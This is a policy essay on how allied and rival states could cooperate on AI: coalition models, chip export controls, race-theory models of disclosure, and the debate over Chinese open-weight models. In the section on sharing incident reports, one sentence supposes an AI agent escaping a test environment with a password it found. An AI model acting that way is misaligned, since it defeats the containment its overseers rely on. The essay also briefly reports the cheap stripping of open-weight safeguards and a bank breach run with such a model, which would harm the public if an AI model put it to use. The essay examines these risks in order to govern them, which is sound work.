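| A Manhattan Project for AI | Federal money and the work of American companies | Presumably models and methods | The US government |
| A coalition of democracies | Chips, chip-making tools, safety rules and defence | Chips and chip-making tools | Each state for itself |
| An Intelsat for AI | Money, compute and a single developer | Model weights and the right to train rival models | Shareholders, with an American majority |
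| A CERN for AI | A laboratory, its computers and its staff | Nothing, if it published everything | The member states, with one vote each |
| A joint open-weight model | Money, compute and staff | At most the training data | The states that pay for it |

How well each arrangement would work depends on how much compute and talent members add, how many secrets they leak, how much competition they give up and whether allies trust it to last.

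### One national or Western project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first was to fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI roughly as AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work.

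Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The recommendation therefore did not settle whether the companies would merge or what information they would share. The plan was also purely American, unlike the original Manhattan Project. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still competing.

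Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether a merger would be wise in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they called a rough research note. Combining the companies' compute would give a single project a head start. By the earlier formula for the lag, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a project that merged three equal laboratories would start almost six months ahead of where any one of them had been:

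log 3 / log 10 ≈ 0.48 years.

But Hadshar and Davidson also expected more bureaucracy and less innovation. The project would lose its head start in just under five years if these slowed progress by a tenth, and in less than one year if they halved it. China might also merge its own developers, or try to delay the American project by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

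A single project would have fewer computer systems to protect and could use the government's best security. It would also be a more tempting target, so thieves would probably try harder and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson saw no reason why the American government could not secure several companies instead, though they admitted they were not security experts.

Hadshar and Davidson worried mainly that a single project would concentrate power. It could keep its best model to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to keep up with one another. Fewer independent experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could find it easier to seize control of the country. Allies would depend on decisions made in Washington, as Britain did when the McMahon Act of 1946 shut it out of nuclear work it had helped to start. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project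 would probably do more harm than good, but they were very unsure.

The note also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, China might lack the compute to respond, in which case a merger would widen the American lead. The November 2026 chip rule makes this more plausible than it was in 2024. The note gives less attention to whether a merged project would be faster, and nobody has tested how much a merger would slow research at today's laboratories.

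Some of their suggestions would keep part of the benefit without a full merger. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly older models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the government could make the leading company sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, this would limit the company's lead to about 12 months. Every buyer would need good security, or the rule would also limit the country's lead over China.

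### A coalition that shares chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a looser arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, track attempts at misuse together and help defend one another against hostile uses of AI. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, including a ban on using AI for repression.

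Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic and its competitors keep their weights and research private and continue to compete, so the coalition would avoid most of the drawbacks of a merger. Members would also share fewer secrets across borders, because they would mainly exchange goods.

The plan also fits what the allies have to offer. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, adding a quarter to American compute would move the coalition forward by about five weeks, while helping to halve the compute available to Chinese developers would increase China's lag by more than three and a half months. American companies can already buy Dutch and Japanese tools, or chips made with them, so the coalition would gain mostly by slowing China and could keep its lead without progressing faster itself.

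A formal alliance would probably bring American laboratories few ideas that they could not already get, but it could help much more with tools and energy, because governments control export licences and power supplies. Foreign researchers already publish papers, move to American companies or work for them abroad, as many do at Google DeepMind in London. The wartime exchange of radar secrets is a good reason to doubt that allies matter mainly for their hardware, since nobody can predict which ally will have the next idea as valuable as the British magnetron. In 1940, however, the magnetron was a military secret that only a government could hand over.

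The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objected that Amodei's plan would have democracies wall themselves off from autocracies. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition, but he also wants countries that stay out to be at a growing disadvantage. A government that sees the coalition as a threat could respond by speeding up its own work. Anthropic argues that a commanding lead for democracies by 2028 would prevent a dangerous neck-and-neck race. A large enough lead could do this, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in stricter chip controls.

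### Controls on Dutch and Japanese chip tools

The most important part of this coalition already exists, though its members are quarrelling over it. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. It has never shipped China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023, the Dutch government also restricted exports of some older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and Japan introduced its own controls.

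Each government still writes its own export rules, so a Chinese factory may be able to buy from a Dutch or Japanese company what an American company is not allowed to sell. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to close these gaps. According to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), the bill would ban sales to China of the most important tools that China cannot make itself, and would stop companies from servicing equipment at factories run by five leading Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei.

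The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give American agencies 150 days to certify that allied supplier countries had adopted matching controls. If the allies had not, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to foreign equipment containing American components, software or technology. The government could grant a waiver if talks needed more time.

The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The cost would fall unevenly. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. Stanciuc says China accounted for nearly a third of the company's 2025 revenue, although a later article puts the share at about a fifth. Japanese toolmakers such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron could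 also lose sales.

The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package on 3 December 2026, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). But days later, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and that Congress might have to postpone it. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, wanted allies to agree on controls through consultation.

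ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools sooner. Building them could take a long time. The Soviet Union struggled even to run the memory factory it bought from Japan, and building a lithography machine requires far more tacit knowledge than using one. China, however, has a huge civilian electronics industry with demanding customers, which the Soviet Union lacked. The controls may therefore give the allies a lead of several years, but not a permanent one, and no one knows how long it would last.

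The sponsors answer the Dutch complaint by saying that diplomacy comes first and the deadline only gives it force. The threat may well tighten controls in the short run, but an ally that complies under threat has less reason to volunteer information about loopholes or to design the next tool around American parts. CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, decided by consensus, which was slow but left members with less to resent.

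### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched a wider grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on the supply chains that AI needs. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia as its first members.

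Pax Silica has grown quickly. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, welcomed Qatar early in 2026 in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, and India joined in February. The European Union signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new members that week. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration that favoured economic growth over strict regulation of AI.

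Members coordinate policies and projects along the supply chain, from raw materials to data centres. They do not build a model together, and each keeps its own laws. The Gulf states bring energy and money, Japan brings chip-making tools and South Korea brings memory chips. This arrangement is close to the exchange Amodei wants, except that the United States has chosen partners for their place in the supply chain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, so it is hard to see how they could belong to a coalition of democracies.

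In November 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration does not cover the Netherlands, whose machines matter most, or the European Union. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

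Signing it did not earn every member full trust. The new American chip rule that same week covered countries including Singapore, a signatory. A coalition that grows this fast gains suppliers and customers, but each new member is another place from which chips can be diverted.

Allies also have doubts about Pax Silica. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees it partly as a way to promote the American technology stack, the chips, cloud services and models that customers buy together. Members that buy the whole stack become more dependent on the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute adds that Europe has little bargaining power, despite being home to ASML, because it has no common policy for its chip industry. The EU seems to be hedging, since it joined shortly after the Commission adopted a package on technological sovereignty that included new support for European chipmaking.

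### What CERN and Intelsat shared

A multinational body could build AI itself instead of coordinating suppliers. Many advocates would model it on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. They pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public.

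CERN is thus an open coalition in the full sense, but it has kept some competition. Two teams, each with its own detector, looked for the Higgs boson at the same accelerator and announced its discovery together in 2012. An AI laboratory could copy this by giving rival teams equal shares of one large data centre. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited CERN as the model for a plan to build AI "gigafactories", large data centres with public funding.

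CERN's treaty, which requires it to publish its results, would be a poor fit for a frontier model. A new particle has no immediate military or commercial use, so CERN's members lose nothing when a rival reads about it. If an AI laboratory published everything, its members would pay for a model that China could use the same day. The laboratory could keep its results secret to prevent this, but then it would no longer be much like CERN.

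Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat is a better model because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use of the network, and their votes depended on their investment. The United States began with a share of about 61 per cent, held through a private company, Comsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969.

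Intelsat's members shared the costs, the income and the service, but much less of the engineering. American companies built the early satellites and NASA launched them. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that states can jointly own a strategic technology, but little evidence that pooling helps them invent one. The other members also resented American control, which a permanent agreement reduced in 1973. When France and Germany built their own communications satellite, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane.

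MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project and divide control over its compute and weights among themselves. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

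The plan would therefore deliberately give up competition to gain time for safety work. This might slow members down, which MacAskill would accept. On speed alone, it has the same weakness as a single national project, and governments would also have to reach agreement. It is still a better offer for allies than a purely American project, because they would own a share and could see more of what was happening. But with 52 per cent, the United States would win any vote that needed only a simple majority, so the allies' protection would depend on which decisions required a larger one.

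A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multinational project could stop its technology from spreading. Suppose each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. With one member the yearly risk is 5 per cent, but with ten it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Intelsat did not face this problem to the same degree, because making a phone call through a satellite does not help anyone copy it. An AI project could still borrow from its structure. Intelsat's members owned shares without holding the blueprints, and governments could likewise vote, inspect and use the model while a small staff guarded the weights. This would lower the risk, although governments without access to the weights would have to trust those who had it. Britain accepted similar terms in the Quebec Agreement and regretted it after the war.

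### An open-weight model built by allies

Supporters of public AI want allied states to pay for a model together and publish it. BigScience and the Swiss builders of Apertus have shown that public institutions can do this on a modest scale. Allied governments could combine supercomputers, hire a permanent staff and release a new model every year. Each government would keep a copy that no foreign government or company could switch off, so this plan requires less trust between allies than the other proposals.

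The drawback of publishing the allied model's weights is that rivals would get the model too. Chinese developers already have Kimi K3.1 Pro and would learn little from a weaker allied model. Their gain would be serious only if the allied model were better than the best Chinese one, and publishing a frontier model would immediately end its builders' lead in usable capability. In that case, the allies could keep the newest version to themselves until an equally good open-weight model existed elsewhere, and then publish it.

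Allied states may have reason to fund a shared model even if it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo, which anyone can download for free. Companies can stop publishing their models, as Meta did for a time. A country that had only downloaded models would then have an ageing copy and nobody who knew how to train a replacement. The public money would mainly pay for that tacit knowledge.

The Chinese companies' record suggests that the allies could stay fairly close to the leaders on a smaller budget. But those companies probably benefited from distillation, which American developers forbid their competitors to use. The allies would have to negotiate permission or accept a longer lag. They would also need to avoid the compromises that weakened the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers, a project in which each partner wanted part of the work for its own industry.

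### Testing models together

The most advanced scientific cooperation between allied governments is on how to test AI. Governments began the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

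The institutes pool methods and staff time, and publish advice on good practice. They have run three joint exercises. The first two, held between November 2024 and February 2025, covered language models, and the third covered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Testing the same system in several countries can reveal whether a result depends on the language or on how a laboratory set up the test. Developers keep their model weights to themselves, so little can leak, and the companies continue to compete.

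American support for the network has become more conditional. UK AISI does not name the American institute, CAISI, among the participants in the third exercise. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, but two months later NIST wrote that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". An ally could reasonably do the same, and the members can still agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills while disagreeing about who should be allowed to buy the model.

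Joint testing does not make any member's models more capable, but it could make the larger proposals easier to carry out. Amodei's coalition would need common safety tests, and the shareholders of an Intelsat for AI would need a way to check what their project had built without receiving a copy of it.

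## What rival states could share and what they would withhold

Most plans for allied AI development treat China as an outsider. Niels Bohr, by contrast, proposed that rivals be open with each other about the atomic bomb, so that fear of secret work would not drive them into an arms race.

### Bohr's open world

Bohr learned the details of the Anglo-American bomb project in 1943 and contributed to it. According to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*, he worried more about its political consequences than about the scientific problems. He expected competing secret laboratories, each afraid of a breakthrough by the other, to shape relations between the great powers. He therefore urged American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, that the weapon was coming, but he did not ask them to hand over the design. In his 1950 open letter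 to the United Nations, he went further and called for a free exchange of information between all countries.

Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and dismissed his idea of warning Stalin about the bomb. He thought the weapon was "just a bigger bomb" that made "no difference to the principles of war", so he saw no need for a new kind of diplomacy. Roosevelt was friendlier, but that September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Warning Stalin would have reduced their advantage at once, while any Soviet restraint would have come later, if at all.

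The secret was worth less than they believed, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Bohr was also right that the bomb would transform relations between the great powers, but that does not show his remedy would have worked. Stalin could have listened to the warning and ordered his scientists to hurry. When Bohr published his letter in June 1950, the Soviet Union had already tested its own bomb, and the Korean War was about two weeks away.

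### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Later researchers built mathematical models of one part of Bohr's question, whether rivals take more care when each knows how capable the other is. A state can reveal its capability without sharing its technology, for example by announcing a model's test score without explaining how it trained the model.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The team with the best performance builds the AI, with ties going to the more capable team. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − enmity if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.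 At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 1.0. If both know these figures, the follower gives up all safety, because a safe defeat is worth nothing to it, and performs at 1.0. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2 if it wants to win, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, and that its rival's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best safety level is then

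*s* = *x* / (1 + enmity).

The leader chooses a level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. It would choose the same level against a much weaker follower, because it cannot tell the two followers apart.

| Follower's capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are secret | Chance of disaster if both sides know them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (close behind) | 40% | 80% |
| 0.1 (far behind) | 40% | 0% |

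Teams that know their rival's capability take less risk when the two are unequal and more when they are close. In this example, the average chance of disaster across all possible pairs of capabilities is 33 per cent under secrecy and 42 per cent when both teams know each other's capabilities. If the teams did not know even their own capability, both would choose full safety.

These formulas are a limiting case of a more general model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors allowed for luck, so that

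chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

When luck matters a great deal, a team gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing each other's capabilities made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. They inferred that rivals should disclose their capabilities early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and be more cautious about disclosure near the end.

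The researchers illustrated this with Cold War cases. In October 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that the race was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project he had allowed to drift. In the missile race, secrecy was harmful because American leaders wrongly believed they were far behind, and by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals into a race. The cases fit the model well, but the researchers chose them knowing how they had ended, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

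The advice for AI has changed since 2023, when Emery-Xu and his co-authors cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. That suggested low decisiveness and favoured disclosure. Progress has since been much faster, and steady enough that more money and compute bring fairly predictable gains, so decisiveness has probably risen. The best Chinese and American models are also only months apart. In the race model, mutual knowledge is most dangerous under these conditions. However, each side can already tell from public benchmarks roughly where the other stands, so the main thing left to disclose is how good the unreleased models are.

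Bohr's main hope was that openness would reduce enmity, but neither model tests this because both treat enmity as fixed. In the example, when both sides know the capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by enmity. Openness would have to cut enmity from 1 to a third to bring the chance of disaster back down to 40 per cent, the level in the secret race. That is a lot to expect from exchanging information, though perhaps not from the wider political settlement Bohr had in mind.

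### Technology in exchange for restraint

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that many more countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, those countries would forgo nuclear weapons, and in return the states that already had them would share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps members run their reactors safely and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

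About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) gave part of the credit to the exchange and part to the protection that nuclear-armed states offer their allies. The exchange also had a drawback, because civilian help can spread military skills. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

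Stafford and Trager modelled a similar exchange for AI, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a follower stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. They explain why sharing can succeed where payments fail. If the leader pays the follower every year to stay out of the race, it has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Shared research keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives both a reason to keep their promises. Stafford and Trager found that such a deal can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

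Whether the leader and a follower can reach a deal depends partly on the gap between them. If the rewards of winning are high, a follower that is far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to get a deal, and one that is almost level may prefer to try to win.

The leader could run the exchange simply by handing over all its research up to a certain date. But China's best open-weight models trail the American leaders by only a few months on most measures, so year-old research would be of little use to Chinese developers, and American companies would be unlikely to share anything newer. The exchange might work better with countries that have no frontier developer, which resemble most of the countries that signed the nuclear treaty.

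Nuclear technology was also easier to divide into civilian and military uses. A power station cannot explode like a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. The same AI model can write business software and attack a bank, so it is much harder to share only the civilian uses. The bargain also keeps the follower close to the leader, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that close races are the most dangerous. If the bargain collapsed, both sides would resume racing with a smaller gap between them than before.

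### What could pass between rivals

Rival states can share some things without agreeing on a grand exchange, and the possible exchanges carry very different risks. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre suggest that the United States and China begin by sharing information about AI incidents and good practice in safety and control. They compare this to the limits that the Americans and the Soviets placed on their nuclear competition.

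| What passes | Who gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Both, if their systems share the flaw | Someone exploits the flaw before its repair |
| Safety methods | Both, and everyone a disaster would harm | The methods also make models more capable |
| Evidence for verification | Both, if each fears that the other is cheating | Inspectors learn military or commercial secrets |
| Model weights | Mainly followers and ordinary users | Nobody can take the weights back |
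| Training methods | Mainly followers | The leader loses its advantage |

An incident report might describe how an AI agent got out of a test environment by using a password it had found, so that a rival state could check its own systems for the same weakness. The report need not reveal how the developer trained the agent, so the leading state would give away little. The two governments could withhold the technical details from the public until both had made repairs, a practice known in software security as coordinated disclosure. Governments are more likely to report too little than too much, since an honest report embarrasses the government that sends it. For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on bad meat, when the anthrax had leaked from a military facility.

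Safety methods are worth giving away if a rival's accident would also harm the giver. In the race example, suppose a new method halves the performance lost for each unit of safety. The leader, still 0.2 ahead, can now raise its safety level to 0.4 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent. But if the same method also raises the follower's capability by 0.1, the gap halves, the leader has to return to a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster goes back to 80 per cent. A way of testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon should therefore be safer to share than a training technique that makes models follow instructions better, because the training technique would also make the rival's products more useful.

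A state could share evidence that it is keeping a promise. Inspectors might count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use or check records of large training runs without seeing the model. Weak evidence may not convince a rival. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it let reporters watch the destruction of its stocks, yet Soviet officials kept saying that the programme existed. But strong evidence reveals how much compute each side has, and two rivals who discover that they are nearly level may race harder.

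Unlike the other things rivals could share, weights and training methods mainly transfer capability, so a leader loses more by publishing them than a follower does. Weights carry an added risk because developers lose control of them once they are published (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A leader that shares a training method by mistake can invent a better one, but it cannot stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

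### Washington's debate over Chinese open weights

In 2026, American officials had to decide whether American companies should be free to use the AI models that Chinese laboratories were giving away. Some officials had wanted restrictions since at least 2025, when the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies would then have needed a licence to deal with them. The White House also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared slowing innovation killed these plans. A government panel later approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but in June 2026 the administration held off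 to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the idea. Within days, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting for such copying, though Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration still generally supported open weights. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarised *New York Times* reporting.

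In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest case against relying on Chinese models, comparing them to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models could be harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. The committees also warned that the models might behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss, and that developers were already tightening their licences. Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

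The committees also worried about misuse. They wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. In September and October, an attacker had used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions.

In July, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that downloadable models lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. Its signatories granted that developers cannot recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that depending on a few closed models creates its own weak points. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Most of the big technology companies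 among them had business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

The closed laboratories had commercial interests too. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI later signed the open letter, while Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The report and Amodei's statement could both be true, since many restrictions are less severe than a ban.

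Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using the models would do nothing about the dangers that worried him most. Criminals would still download the models, and the Chinese army could use one that its developers had never published. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. He feared that an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

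His argument against a ban is strong on misuse. A rule against American companies using DeepSeek would not have prevented the Korean attacks, which are a reason for banks to improve their defences. Restrictions could do more about dependence and hidden flaws, especially in power grids and government agencies, where replacing a model would be slow and a failure would be serious. That supports limits on particular uses. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed a middle course of letting any model, Chinese or American, enter the market if it passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

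The administration did not impose a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models. In August, it told American companies that its new voluntary testing framework would not cover them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework in mid-October. By then, it also had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower response that combined technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. The House committees' November recommendations also began with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models were in use.

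The exemption is awkward because the framework covers American closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, and omits open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The framework is voluntary, however, and Chinese companies had little reason to take part. Governments can also test open weights without anyone's permission. The American and British institutes evaluated Kimi K3's cyber skills in July and found them well below those of the leading models. But an institute that must wait for the weights to be published can only warn the public about a dangerous model, not prevent its release.

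### Slowing down without losing the lead

Some AI company employees want rivals to share control over the pace of development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. It had 1,324 employee signatures by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The emphasis on tools makes sense because neither rival can safely slow down unless it can check that the other has slowed down too.

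Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation that would not depend on China's agreement. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

If only the leader waits, its lead shrinks. If China is four months behind and keeps going, one 90-day wait would cut the lead to about one month, and a second would put China about two months ahead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on distillation and the leaders withhold the new model during the wait, since there would be nothing new to distil. Chip controls could also give the leaders some time.

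If both sides waited equally long, the lag would stay at four months and each would have more time for safety work. The follower might still suspect the leader of training in secret during the wait. Counting chips would not rule this out, because the same chips can be used to run models for customers or to train the next model. Inspectors would have to check how the chips were being used, inside the data centres that both countries guard most closely.
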